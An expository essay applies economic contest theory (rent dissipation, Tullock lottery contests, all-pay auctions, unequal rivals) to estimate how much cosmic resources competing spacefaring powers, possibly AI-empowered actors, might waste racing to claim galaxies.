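# Contest Theory and the Waste of Cosmic Resources in Competition

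## Rents, contests and resources beyond Earth

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies competitions in which every rival uses up resources trying to win, whether or not it succeeds. Lobbying for an import licence, patent races and wars over territory are all contests. Economists who study contests mostly want to know how much of the value at stake the rivals use up in competing for it. Some researchers who study the long-term future have applied the same question to outer space. They ask how much would remain to use if several powers became able to travel to stars that nobody yet owned and competed for everything within reach.

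Nobody knows how much of their resources space settlers would use up by expanding, and guesses vary widely. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), a study of very fast settlement by technologically mature civilisations, sets out two possibilities. Expansion might use up much of what the settlers have, as the economist Robin Hanson warned when he wrote of burning the cosmic commons, or even very aggressive settlers might leave a great deal to live on. Economics is relevant because economists have argued for half a century about a similar claim, that competition for a prize can consume the whole prize.

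### The vocabulary of contests

In economics, a rent is the gain from holding something valuable, beyond what it cost to bring it into use. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, an encyclopedia entry on one of the field's founders, defines a producer's rent as what the producer receives minus the least it would have accepted. An unclaimed star carries a large rent, since whoever claims it gets its matter and energy for little more than the cost of going there and setting up. The prize, written V, is the total value the rivals compete for. Effort is whatever a rival spends to improve its chance of winning or its share of the prize, and the rival loses that spending even if it wins.

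A contest success function is the rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. The usual one comes from Tullock. It gives rival i, who spends effort e_i against n − 1 others, the chance

p_i = e_i^r / (e_1^r + e_2^r + … + e_n^r)

The exponent r measures decisiveness, which is how much a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. A rival that spends twice as much effort as its one opponent wins with a chance of 2 in 3 when r is 1, 8 in 9 when r is 3, and better than 99.9 percent when r is 10. At r = 1 the contest works like a lottery in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the rival with the highest effort is certain to win and no rival recovers the effort it spent. One can also read p_i as a share of the prize, which suits galaxies because two powers can divide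 one. Hillman and Long (2017) point out in *The social cost of contestable benefits* that a risk-averse rival will not treat the two readings as equivalent.

The dissipation rate is total effort divided by the value of the prize. Economists call dissipation full when the expected rate is one. The expected rate cannot exceed one if rivals value the prize equally and calculate correctly, because their combined expected gain is the value of the prize minus their expected total effort. If that gain were negative, at least one rival would do better by not competing.

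The loss share has a larger denominator than the dissipation rate. It divides the resources spent on competing by the prize plus everything the rivals held at the start. Suppose two powers own 50 stars each and compete for one more, with all 101 stars equally valuable, and each spends half a star's worth of resources. Together they spend one star to win one star, so the dissipation rate is 1, while the loss share is 1/101, or about 1 percent. If they had started with half a star each, they would have spent everything they owned. The dissipation rate would still be 1, but the loss share would be a half. So even when dissipation is full, one can conclude little about how much of the universe survives without knowing what the rivals owned beforehand.

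### From monopoly profits to full dissipation

The idea that competitors can use up the full value of a prize in competing for it began with a puzzle about monopoly. When a monopolist raises its price, some customers buy something else instead, and their loss, which benefits nobody, is called the deadweight loss. Other customers stay and pay the monopolist more. Economists of the 1950s left this extra payment out of the cost of monopoly because they saw it as a transfer between members of society. In 1954 Arnold Harberger estimated the deadweight loss for the United States at roughly 0.1 percent of national product. The small figure surprised Harberger and was awkward for economists, who had spent decades denouncing monopoly.

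Gordon Tullock proposed in 1967 that a monopolist may already have spent most of its profit on becoming a monopolist. His retrospective essay *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) gives an example. A firm in a competitive industry could earn $100 if every other firm left, and it can force them out for $99. It gains by doing so, but proper accounts show a profit of only $1. An economist looking for monopoly profits therefore finds almost nothing, although $99 worth of resources has gone into the barrier to competition. Three journals rejected the 1967 paper, two on the ground that it was wrong and the third because its ideas were supposedly already well known.

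Seven years later, apparently without having seen Tullock's paper, Krueger named the activity rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*. She studied import licences in countries that ration imports. Where officials allocate licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm with idle machines may still build more plant to get more licences. The total number of licences is fixed, so the new plant adds nothing to what the country can import. Where officials divide licences among all wholesalers who apply, too many small wholesalers enter the business. In her formal model, competing for licences takes workers away from farming and distribution, so the country produces less than it could. She estimated the rents at 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964 but, as the economist David Henderson notes, did not estimate what fraction of them the competition consumed.

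The boldest version came from a legal scholar. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a working paper that he published in a journal the next year, made two simplifying assumptions:

- Becoming a monopolist is itself a competitive activity, so the expected profit from trying is zero. Firms keep spending until one more dollar adds only one dollar to the expected value of holding the monopoly.
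- The costs of becoming a monopolist are constant, so that all the firms' spending adds up to the expected value of the monopoly.

Under these assumptions, customers' higher payments are a measure of waste rather than a harmless transfer. Posner took Harberger's estimate of a deadweight loss of 0.1 percent of national product, along with the associated price rise of about 6 percent, and calculated a total cost of about 3.4 percent, more than thirty times as much. He did not trust the result because Harberger had inferred the price rise from unusually high profits. If firms compete profits away while trying to get a monopoly, as Posner's own theory holds, high profits are a poor way to detect monopoly pricing.

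Hillman and Long observe that all three of these early accounts assumed complete dissipation, which is a strong assumption. A firm that spends until its last dollar only breaks even can still profit on the earlier dollars, so the marginal rule alone does not bring profit down to zero. Something must also remove the advantage of any firm that can compete more cheaply than the rest. Rogerson (1979), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a game-theoretic reply to Posner under the same title, showed that favoured firms keep part of the rent if firms differ in their fixed costs or if the holder of a franchise has an edge at the next hearing. Tullock, too, came to doubt that full dissipation was common, because the lobbying he could observe looked small next to the rents.

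### Transfers and burned stars

Wealth that one competitor gives up can remain available to others. A bribe moves wealth from a firm to an official, who can use it as well as the firm could. Similarly, stealing a radio leaves the number of radios unchanged. Hillman and Long attribute the social loss to the time and resources that thieves use up before the theft, when nobody knows which of them will succeed. Posner adds what the victims spend on protection.

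Krueger saw that even a bribe can cause waste indirectly. If officials live well on bribes, people compete to become officials. They pay for more education than they would otherwise want, and some accept unemployment while they wait for a post. The bribe itself is still a transfer, but the hope of receiving bribes creates a second contest, which uses up real resources.

The line between a transfer and waste is easier to draw when the contest is over stars. If one power gives another matter to keep out of a region, that matter still exists afterwards, but the fuel used in a race to claim the region is lost to both winner and loser. In Sandberg's calculations, a civilisation launches its probes by converting mass entirely into energy, and accelerating each tonne of probe to about 87 percent of the speed of light takes at least one more tonne of matter.

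Some of this spending would happen without any rival. A lone settler must also send probes, and would use some resources to make them faster, because the expansion of the universe keeps moving galaxies out of range. The contest wastes only the resources that go into additional speed, duplicate probes and weapons that a lone settler would do without, so an estimate that counts every launch as waste is too high.

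### The size of the prize

The Milky Way contains between 100 and 400 billion stars. Beyond it, cosmic expansion limits what anyone can ever claim, because it carries distant galaxies away too fast for a probe launched now to catch them. Sandberg estimates that a probe travelling at practically the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 4.7 billion parsecs (15 billion light-years) away. Slower probes would not get as far. The region within that limit contains, very roughly, 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way.

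Most of the reachable matter is far away, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. Nearly half of the matter lies in the outermost fifth of the distance. A power that took only the nearby galaxies would leave almost the whole prize to others.

Sandberg assumes that a claim to a galaxy, once made, is secure, because a civilisation able to turn matter into energy can also ruin what it holds. Faced with an invader, it could dissipate the resources, and the invader would have made a long voyage for nothing. Invasion therefore makes no sense for anyone who wants the resources themselves, though Sandberg acknowledges that an invader may have other goals. The argument also depends on the invader believing that the holder would carry out the threat. If it holds even approximately, the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, and the competition takes place almost entirely in the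 launching and the travelling. If it fails, the first arrivals have to keep devoting resources to defence for as long as they want to hold what they claimed.

### Who would compete

The contestants in this literature are mostly AI-empowered actors, meaning states, companies, groups or AI systems whose ability to compete comes mainly from advanced AI. How many there would be is an open question. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft from a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, examines whether one superintelligence will shape the future or several will, through cooperation or conflict. With only one, there may be no contest unless it encounters aliens.

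People who write about this subject connect it to AI because they expect machines to do the work. Settlement on this scale needs mines, factories and launchers that can operate far from any human workforce and build more of themselves. Sandberg assumes full automation, and cites earlier work in which he and a co-author found that a small fraction of one solar system would be enough to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. In theory, growth by copying can be very fast. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, starts with a colony of a billion kilograms that doubles every month. It reaches the mass of the planet Mercury, about 10^23 kilograms, in roughly four years. The monthly doubling is an assumption, and the commenter ignores the problem of getting rid of heat. Still, the calculation explains why people who expect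 advanced AI soon don't think the question belongs only to the very distant future.

### Conditions for losing everything

The full-loss claim would mean that rivals for this prize use up resources worth as much as all those galaxies. This follows only if several conditions all hold.

- The rivals must be evenly matched. A weaker rival that expects to lose cuts its spending, and the stronger one then needs less to stay ahead. In Sandberg's simplest race, two groups start together with full knowledge of each other, and the richer one sends the same probes to the same places a little faster and takes everything. The poorer group has no reason to launch.
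- The contest must be decisive, so that a slightly larger effort wins. Where a small lead hardly changes the outcome, rivals stop spending sooner. Hillman and Long give unrestricted entry as another route to the same loss: under many contest rules, the dissipation rate climbs towards one as the number of rivals grows.
- Effort must be pure waste. A patent race at least leaves an invention behind, and a settlement race might leave better engines, or bring galaxies into use earlier.
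- The rivals must own enough to burn. Two powers that each consume an entire star in a race for a galaxy of 100 billion stars have spent one part in 50 billion of the prize. The danger returns if they can put the stars they win into the next round of the race.
- No binding agreement can be available. Under full dissipation each of the matched rivals expects to gain nothing from the contest, so any division that they could trust, and that gave each of them something, would leave them all better off than racing.

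## Lottery contests and the share of a prize they consume

Two equal rivals in a lottery contest spend half the value of the prize between them, and a hundred equal rivals spend 99 percent of it. These figures come from Tullock's 1980 model, which let economists calculate the dissipation rate instead of assuming, as Posner had, that it was one. In this model, dissipation is full for some combinations of decisiveness and number of rivals and much lower for others.

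### The equilibrium, step by step

Suppose that n rivals all value the prize at V and choose their efforts at the same time, and that each unit of effort costs one unit of resources. Rival i's expected gain is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus its effort:

u_i = V · e_i^r / (e_1^r + … + e_n^r) − e_i

A set of efforts is an equilibrium if no rival could gain by changing only its own effort. Finding it takes four steps.

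1. A small increase in effort raises rival i's chance of winning, p_i, at the rate r · p_i(1 − p_i)/e_i. The rival should keep adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when e_i = r · V · p_i(1 − p_i).
2. Equal rivals who spend the same amount each have a chance of 1/n. Putting that into the first step gives an effort of r(n − 1)V/n² each.
3. Total effort is n times as much, or r(n − 1)V/n. Dividing by V gives a dissipation rate of r(n − 1)/n.
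4. Each rival's expected gain is V/n − r(n − 1)V/n². A rival can always get zero by spending nothing, so it will compete only if this gain is at least zero, which requires r to be no more than n/(n − 1).

The first step finds a point where the expected gain is level, which need not be a maximum. If r is 1 or less, it is a maximum, because each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. If r is above 1, a very small effort adds almost nothing to that chance. *Extractive Contest Design* (Kawamori 2020) proves for r equal to 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on that a rival's expected gain first falls as the rival adds effort, then rises to the level point, then falls again. The rival's only other option to consider is making no effort, which the fourth step covers.

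| Rivals (n) | Dissipation rate, r = 0.1 | Dissipation rate, r = 1 | Each rival's expected gain, r = 1 | Highest r for which the formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 50% | 25% of V | 2 |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% of V | 1.11 |
| 100 | 9.9% | 99% | 0.01% of V | 1.01 |

A hundred rivals at r = 0.1 waste a much smaller share of the prize than two rivals at r = 1. When r is 1 or less, the dissipation rate stays below r however many rivals join. So even many rivals can't waste most of a prize unless extra effort substantially affects who wins it.

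At the upper limit, where r equals n/(n − 1), each rival spends V/n, so their total spending equals the value of the prize. Kawamori's results imply that three rivals at r = 1.5 have more than one equilibrium, so the outcome may depend on what they expect of each other. All three may spend a third of V each, which uses up the whole prize, or two may spend 37.5 percent of V each while the third stays out, which leaves a quarter of it unspent. Above the limit, the effort in the second step would leave every rival with an expected loss, so they cannot all choose it. Contests with r of 2 or more behave much like all-pay auctions.

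### Where decisiveness comes from

Since the loss is proportional to r, applying the model to space requires at least a rough estimate of r. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) interprets the exponent r as a measure of how well a contest's organiser can observe the contestants' efforts. A race to an unclaimed star has no organiser, so r would have to depend on technology and luck.

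*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013), a review of the foundations of these formulas, describes one such derivation. Each rival's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock, and the best performance wins. If the shocks follow a particular distribution, Tullock's formula gives the exact chances of winning. The less the shocks vary, the higher r is.

They also report that a research tournament is a lottery contest with r = 1 when firms pay for experiments, each experiment is an independent draw from the same distribution of ideas, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. A firm that runs 60 of the 100 experiments in such a tournament has a 60 percent chance of finding the best idea.

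The same reasoning applies to probes. Suppose two powers send identical probes from equal distances towards one star, each probe suffers its own random delays, and the first to arrive claims the star. Each power's chance of winning equals its share of the probes, so under these assumptions, powers that compete by building more probes are in a lottery contest. The value of r may be different if they compete by building faster probes. If random delays are short compared with the lead that extra speed gives, the faster probe nearly always wins and r is high. If every probe already travels close to the speed of light, more energy adds hardly any lead, and r may be close to zero. There is therefore no reason to expect a single value of r for space settlement as a whole.

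### Two galaxies

In 2026 the computer engineer Wei Dai used a lottery contest to argue that competing settlers might burn a large part of what they own. Two powers each own half of Galaxy 1. They compete for Galaxy 2, which is just as valuable, by using up some of what they hold in Galaxy 1. If power A uses up c_A and power B uses up c_B, A ends with

U_A = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B)

The first term is what A has left of Galaxy 1, and the second is A's share of Galaxy 2. An extra unit of effort uses one unit of A's resources and increases its share at the rate c_B/(c_A + c_B)². Setting this rate equal to one, with both powers spending the same amount c, gives 1/(4c) = 1, so each spends 0.25. Each power keeps 0.25 of Galaxy 1, gains 0.5 of Galaxy 2 and ends with 0.75.

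Together the two powers have used up half a galaxy to win one galaxy, a dissipation rate of 50 percent. Of the two galaxies at the start, 1.5 remain, so the loss share is 25 percent. If they had split Galaxy 2 evenly instead, each would have ended with a whole galaxy's worth. But neither can reach that outcome by holding back alone, because a power that spends nothing while the other spends 0.25 keeps its 0.5 and wins none of Galaxy 2.

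Dai proposed the model in an argument with people who expected settlers to burn very little because, they reasoned, a probe already close to the speed of light gains almost nothing from more energy. Dai replied that settlers could send more ships instead. In Tullock's terms, this is a disagreement about r, and the model does not settle it because Dai assumed r = 1 in the formula for the shares. With r = 0.1, each power would spend 0.025, and the loss share would fall from 25 percent to 2.5 percent.

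The loss share also depends on how much the powers own at the start, which here is one galaxy between them. If they then compete for a third galaxy on the same terms, they burn another half, and the loss share rises to one galaxy out of three. After ten contests in all, they have burned five galaxies out of eleven, or about 45 percent. The loss share approaches the dissipation rate as the winnings grow relative to the original stock. The calculation does not hold for a single prize worth more than two galaxies, because each power would want to spend more than the half galaxy it owns.

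### Unequal rivals

Two powers that set out for the same galaxy would probably not be equals. One might be nearer, or have better engines. Suppose that r = 1 and that effort costs the weaker side k times as much as it costs the stronger side. The weaker side maximises its chance times V minus k times its effort. Working through the same steps, the stronger side makes k times as much effort as the weaker side and wins with a chance of k/(1 + k). Total spending is

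2kV / (1 + k)²

With k = 1 this is half of V, as before. A small disadvantage makes little difference, since the rivals still spend 49.6 percent of V at k = 1.2 and 44 percent at k = 2. At k = 10 they spend 20/121 of V, or about 16.5 percent, and at k = 100 about 2 percent.

When k = 10, the weaker side gives up most of its effort and the stronger side relaxes. If the stronger side spent a quarter of V, as it would against an equal, the weaker side's first unit of effort would add 4 units to its expected winnings but use up 10, so it would not compete. The stronger side could then cut back sharply. But once its effort fell below a tenth of V, the weaker side's first unit would be worth more than 10, and the weaker side would compete again. In equilibrium, each side uses up resources equal to 8.3 percent of V, but the weaker side gets only a tenth as much effort for them and has a 1 in 11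 chance of winning. Its expected gain, net of the resources it uses, is less than 1 percent of V, against 83 percent for the stronger side.

More generally, by the first step of the derivation, a rival's spending is proportional to p(1 − p). Spending is therefore highest when p is a half, because extra effort changes the outcome most when the contest is close. A side that is almost certain to win gains little from more effort, and one that is almost certain to lose can't put in enough to matter.

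A rival that needs ten times the resources for the same effort makes the same choices as one that values the prize a tenth as highly, so results on unequal valuations apply here too. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, shows that if the underdog comes to value the prize more, both sides increase their efforts. Waste therefore rises as the underdog catches up. If the favourite comes to value the prize more, the favourite works harder and the underdog cuts back. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) considers differences in bargaining power as well as in strength and motivation. Bargaining power matters when the rivals can trade the prize afterwards.

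Inequality also changes the effect of decisiveness. If two sides have costs in the ratio k and both still choose to compete, their total spending is 2r · k^r · V/(1 + k^r)². With k = 10, they spend 4.9 percent of V at r = 0.1, 18 percent at r = 0.5 and 16.5 percent at r = 1. Equal rivals would spend 5, 25 and 50 percent. When r is very low, a tenfold disadvantage hardly affects the outcome, so it barely reduces spending, which is small anyway. At higher values of r, the disadvantage discourages the weaker side enough to outweigh the added incentive to compete, and total spending falls.

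### Ratios and differences

In Tullock's formula, a rival's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the efforts. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that rivals sometimes stay at peace, and sometimes one surrenders without a fight, but the formula rules out both. If neither side spends anything and they split the prize, either could take all of it with the smallest effort. If only one side spends, it could always spend less and still take everything, so no level of effort is best for it. Both sides in a ratio contest therefore spend something, however unequal they are.

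Hirshleifer proposed a formula in which the difference between the efforts decides the outcome:

p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(b(e_2 − e_1)))

Here b measures how much a one-unit lead matters. With this function, a side that spends nothing still keeps some chance or share of the prize. Hirshleifer's reason was that finding and extracting the spoils takes effort even for an unopposed victor, who may leave some behind.

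In his first example V is 100 and b is 0.04. If neither side is spending anything, the first unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That gain is worth one unit, the same as the effort spent, so neither side benefits by starting and each keeps an expected 50. If V doubles to 200 and b stays the same, the first unit of effort is worth two and peace breaks down. In general the rivals stay at peace only if b times V is no more than 4. For a galaxy of 100 billion stars, peace would require that spending one star's worth of resources raise the chance of winning by no more than 1 in 100 billion. The ratio form has no such threshold, and its dissipation rate is the same for a prize of any size.

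In his second example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, again with b at 0.04. The first side spends 65.8 and takes 93.3 percent of the prize, while the second spends nothing and keeps 6.7 percent. Under Tullock's formula with r = 1, they would spend 64 and 16, and the weaker side would have a 20 percent chance of winning. The stronger side spends about the same in both cases, so total spending is lower mainly because the weaker side spends nothing. As the two valuations get closer, spending nothing stops being an equilibrium choice for the weaker side, and the rivals have to randomise their efforts.

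Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, approached the choice of formula from the other direction, by asking which general properties lead to which formula. According to Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, this was the first such treatment of Tullock's formula and its generalisations, which remain by far the most popular in the field. The main property behind both the ratio form and the difference form is independence of irrelevant alternatives. As Jia and colleagues explain it, the contest between any two rivals depends on their own efforts and not on anyone else's. One more property separates the two forms:

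- The ratio form follows if multiplying every effort by the same number leaves the chances unchanged. Two probes against one is then the same contest as two billion against one billion.
- The difference form follows if adding the same amount to every effort leaves the chances unchanged. Two probes against one is then the same contest as a billion and two against a billion and one.

For the number of probes sent to an unclaimed star, the first property is much more plausible, because one extra probe in a billion should hardly matter. The second property suits arrival times, because delaying every fleet by a century does not change which one arrives first. But traveling faster takes energy, and each extra unit of energy does not save the same amount of time, so a difference formula in arrival times does not carry over to resources. Other formulas are also possible, and *New contest success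 functions* (2014) derives a family of them that satisfy mixtures of the two properties.

Another reason to doubt independence of irrelevant alternatives in space is that powers have locations. The assumption implies that when a third power joins, it takes from the first two in proportion to what they had. But a newcomer close to one of them would mostly take stars that this neighbour would have claimed, and would barely reduce the distant power's share.

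Both forms also give rivals equal chances when their efforts are equal. Jia and colleagues describe a simple correction that multiplies each side's term in the formula by its own weight. If r is 1 and one side has ten times the weight of the other, perhaps because it is much closer to the star, the loss is the same 16.5 percent as with a tenfold difference in costs.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited fighting on an open, uniform battlefield, with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, and the difference form suited fighting where there are refuges, information is poor and the victor tires or gets distracted. A race to claim an empty star system seems closer to the ratio form, since a power that sends no probes should expect to get nothing if a rival sends some. Fighting over a settled system might be closer to the difference form. The defenders could scatter among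 small bodies far from the star, and the attacker might decide hunting down the last of them was not worth the effort.

### Winning everything or winning a share

Hillman and Long's distinction between a chance of the whole prize and a share of it also affects how much rivals spend, if they are risk-averse and value a galaxy more when they have little else. Dickson et al. (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, examine both kinds of contest and find that such preferences have a crucial effect on the dissipation rate.

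Dai's example can show how large the effect of risk aversion might be. If the powers divide Galaxy 2 according to their efforts, the outcome is certain, so risk aversion has no effect. Each power wants as much as possible in total and spends 0.25, as before.

Now suppose that the winner takes all of Galaxy 2 and that each power values every doubling of its holdings equally, so that going from half a galaxy to one is worth as much as going from one to two. Each power's effort is then about 0.18. The powers spend less because the loser must live on what it did not spend. The dissipation rate falls from 50 percent to about 36 percent, and the loss share from 25 percent to about 18 percent.

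The powers are nevertheless worse off than when they share. One ends with 1.32 galaxies and the other with 0.32, and neither knows beforehand which it will be. Given its preferences, each would trade that gamble for a guaranteed 0.65 of a galaxy, which is less than the 0.75 it gets by sharing. Ranking the two contests by how many stars they burn would reverse the powers' own ranking.

Which case applies depends on whether luck at one star is independent of luck at the others. If two equal powers competed separately and independently for each of 100 billion stars, each would almost certainly get very close to half, with a typical deviation of less than two parts in a million. The split becomes uncertain again if one event affects every star at once. A design flaw that ruined all of one power's probes would leave the entire galaxy to the other, and a single battle for control of the galaxy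 might do the same.

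## All-pay auctions and the full-dissipation result

The race for a galaxy is an all-pay auction if spending more always makes a probe faster and the faster probe always arrives first, because the power that spends more is then certain to win. Two equal powers together spend, on average, resources worth as much as the prize, which is twice what they would spend in a lottery contest. Adding rivals does not change this total. An advantage for one side lowers it, and a large enough advantage lowers it below the lottery figure.

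### Why no fixed bid can last

Economists call effort in such a contest a bid. Suppose two powers each value a galaxy at 100, split it if they tie, and each settle on a definite bid. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, work through the possible combinations of bids, and in each case at least one rival would gain by changing its own:

- If both powers bid and one bids less, the lower bidder pays and gets nothing. It should bid zero.
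- If only one of them bids, it could win with a smaller bid.
- If both bid 60, each gets half the galaxy and ends up 10 behind. Either could bid 61 instead and come out 39 ahead.
- If neither bids, either could take the whole galaxy for almost nothing.

The cycle continues even if one power bids the full 100. That bid keeps the rival out, but the power then has no reason to spend that much, and once it cuts its bid the rival can return.

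Some economists had conjectured that the contest therefore has no equilibrium. Hillman and Samet show that it has one in which the rivals choose their bids at random. The same equilibrium can arise without either power literally randomizing, if each is suitably uncertain about what the other will do, as it might be about plans drawn up in secret.

### Two equal rivals

Suppose power B is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and V. A bid of x by power A then wins with a chance of x/V, so A's expected gain is

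V · (x/V) − x = 0

A's expected gain is zero for every bid from 0 to V, and any bid above V leaves it worse off. A therefore loses nothing by choosing its bid at random in the same way as B, and B then has no reason to change its strategy. Each power bids V/2 on average, so their bids total V on average and the dissipation rate is one. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) show in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that this is the only equilibrium for two equal rivals.

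Rivals in an all-pay auction expect no profit because a bid close to zero almost never wins, so it gains almost nothing. In equilibrium, all the bids a rival is willing to make must have the same expected profit, since otherwise it would drop the worse ones. Large bids therefore gain nothing on average either. In a lottery contest, a small effort gives a real chance of winning, and equal rivals stop increasing their effort while they still expect a profit.

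The bidders' payoff of zero is an average over winning and losing. The higher of the two bids averages two thirds of V and the lower one third, so the winner gains a third of V on average and the loser loses the same amount.

### Any number of equal rivals

With n equal rivals, the symmetric equilibrium has each of them bid no more than x with probability

F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n − 1))

A bid of x wins if it beats all n − 1 others, which happens with probability F(x)^(n − 1). This probability again equals x/V, so the expected gain is zero. Since the rivals together win a prize worth V and make no net gain on average, they must spend an average of V in total, or V/n each.

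Bids become very uneven as the number of bidders grows. With ten bidders, the average bid is a tenth of V, but half of all bids are below V/512, or about 0.2 percent of V. In a typical contest, most of the ten bid very little and one or two bid heavily.

Equal rivals need not all behave alike. Hillman and Samet describe equilibria in which some stay out and the rest bid as they would without them. Baye and colleagues found infinitely many more, in which a rival stays out only part of the time. In one of their examples, three rivals compete for a prize worth 1. One bids nothing half the time and at least 0.25 otherwise, and the other two bid more aggressively in the range it avoids. The first spends 0.292 on average and the others spend 0.354 each, for a total of 1. In all these equilibria, expected total spending equals V, the value of the prize. An all-pay auction needs only two equal rivals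 to reach this full dissipation, while a lottery contest comes close to it only with many rivals.

### Average losses and actual losses

Equal rivals' combined spending never exceeds the value of the prize, V, on average, but it often does in a single contest. With two rivals, each bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and V, so the total exceeds V half the time and 1.5V one time in eight, and it can come close to 2V. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1997), in *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calculate that the chance of the total exceeding V falls only to about 44 percent as the number of rivals grows without limit.

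These losses don't require anyone to miscalculate, unlike the overbidding that experimenters see in people. Each rival accepts a fair gamble, and sometimes several happen to bid high. Contests in which everyone bids low offset these losses on average.

How much this matters depends on how many separate decisions the powers make. If two of them chose an independent bid for each of 100 equally valuable galaxies, their total spending would usually fall within 8 percent of what the galaxies were worth. If each made a single bid for all 100, they might waste almost nothing or almost twice the galaxies' total value.

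A power must own at least V to be able to bid up to V. Two such powers and the prize are together worth at least 3V, so the loss share from one contest is at most a third on average, even though the dissipation rate is one. The loss share could approach two thirds if both powers happen to bid close to V.

### How decisive a contest must be

The full value of the prize can be lost even when the highest effort is not certain to win. Under Tullock's formula with r = 2, twice the effort gives odds of 4 to 1, and two equal rivals still spend V/2 each, for a total of V.

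The usual formula for each rival's effort, rV/4, gives impossible answers when r is above 2. At r = 3, it implies that the two rivals together spend 150 percent of the prize, a figure that one pair of experimenters tested as the theoretical prediction. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that in equilibrium the rivals instead choose their efforts at random, as in the all-pay auction, and derives limits on their total effort.

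Expected total spending is at most V, the value of the prize, as in any contest between two rivals who value the prize equally, because either can avoid an expected loss by spending nothing.

The lower limit on waste depends on how finely the rivals can vary their efforts. If effort comes in whole units and the prize is worth Q of them, then in a symmetric equilibrium the rivals waste at least a fraction 1 − 2/Q of the prize. Baye and colleagues give the example of r = 3 and a prize worth three units. Each rival spends nothing with probability 1/7, one unit with probability 3/7 and two units with probability 3/7. Together they spend 18/7 units on average, which is 86 percent of the prize. With a prize of 80 units, they waste at least 97.5 percent, and this limit approaches 100 percent as the units become very small. A galaxy is worth so many probes that, by this limit, rivals would waste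 nearly all of its value.

Kawamori shows that with more than two rivals, when r is exactly 2 and everyone chooses a definite effort, two rivals spend V/2 each and the others stay out. Total spending is V however many rivals there are. Raising r above 2 gets no more effort from equal contestants. Accordingly, Deng and colleagues find that organisers competing with each other for effort can settle on any r of 2 or more.

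Two further assumptions affect the loss even when rivals are equal:

- **Neutrality towards risk.** Hillman and Samet prove that risk-averse rivals spend less than V in total, however many of them enter. Suppose that two powers would each accept a certain 38 percent of the galaxy in place of an even chance of all of it, regardless of what they already own. For one standard type of preferences that fits this choice, they spend about 84 percent of V.
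- **No minimum bid.** If the cheapest useful bid costs a tenth of V, each of two rivals stays out a tenth of the time, and expected spending falls to 99 percent of V. The rivals do not benefit from the missing 1 percent, because one time in a hundred neither bids and nobody gets the galaxy.

### Unequal rivals

Suppose that effort costs the weaker side k times as much as the stronger side. The weaker side will never exert effort above V/k, since that would cost it more than the galaxy is worth. The stronger side can therefore guarantee a win with effort just above V/k, for a net gain of about V − V/k.

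In equilibrium, the stronger side gains V − V/k on average, and the weaker side gains nothing. The two sides spend the rest of the prize, V/k, competing for it. With a tenfold gap (k = 10), they lose 10 percent of the prize.

*Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) studies the equivalent contest between rivals who value the prize differently. The stronger side chooses its effort uniformly at random between 0 and V/k. The weaker side stays out with probability 1 − 1/k and otherwise chooses its effort the same way. With k = 10, the weaker side stays out nine times in ten and wins one contest in twenty. Each side uses up 5 percent of V on average.

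| Cost disadvantage of the weaker side (k) | Loss in an all-pay auction | Loss in a lottery contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 49.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% |
| 2.41 | 41% | 41% |
| 5 | 20% | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 16.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% |

The two losses are equal when k is 1 + √2, or about 2.4. For larger k, the more decisive contest wastes less, so greater decisiveness does not always mean greater waste.

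Decisiveness has two opposite effects on spending. It makes a small lead more valuable, so evenly matched rivals spend more, but it also lets the stronger side guarantee a win. In an all-pay auction, the stronger side never needs to spend much more than V/k, and a rival that knows this seldom competes. In a lottery contest, neither side can guarantee a win. The weaker side can always get a small chance with a small effort, so it never gives up completely, and the stronger side keeps spending to reduce that chance. When the gap in strength is very large, the lottery contest wastes about twice as much as the all-pay auction.

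A contest other than these two can be the most wasteful. With a tenfold gap, the loss under Tullock's formula peaks at about 19 percent when r is near 0.7 and luck still matters a good deal.

Small differences between rivals save little of the prize. If one rival has a 5 percent cost disadvantage, the loss is still about 95 percent of V. The full-dissipation result is therefore a fair guide for powers that are nearly equal, but a poor one for powers that differ by a factor of five or ten, as AI-empowered actors might.

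With more than two powers, the total loss depends on the gap between the strongest and the next strongest. If a leader faces several equal followers, each with k times its costs, the leader still gains V − V/k and the followers gain nothing, so the total loss is still V/k. If just one follower matches the leader's costs, the loss rises to the whole prize.

Unequal contests may also explain why Tullock observed so little spending on lobbying relative to the rents. Hillman and Riley argue that differences in valuation discourage those who value the prize less. This leaves few active lobbyists, who spend little compared with the value of the prize.

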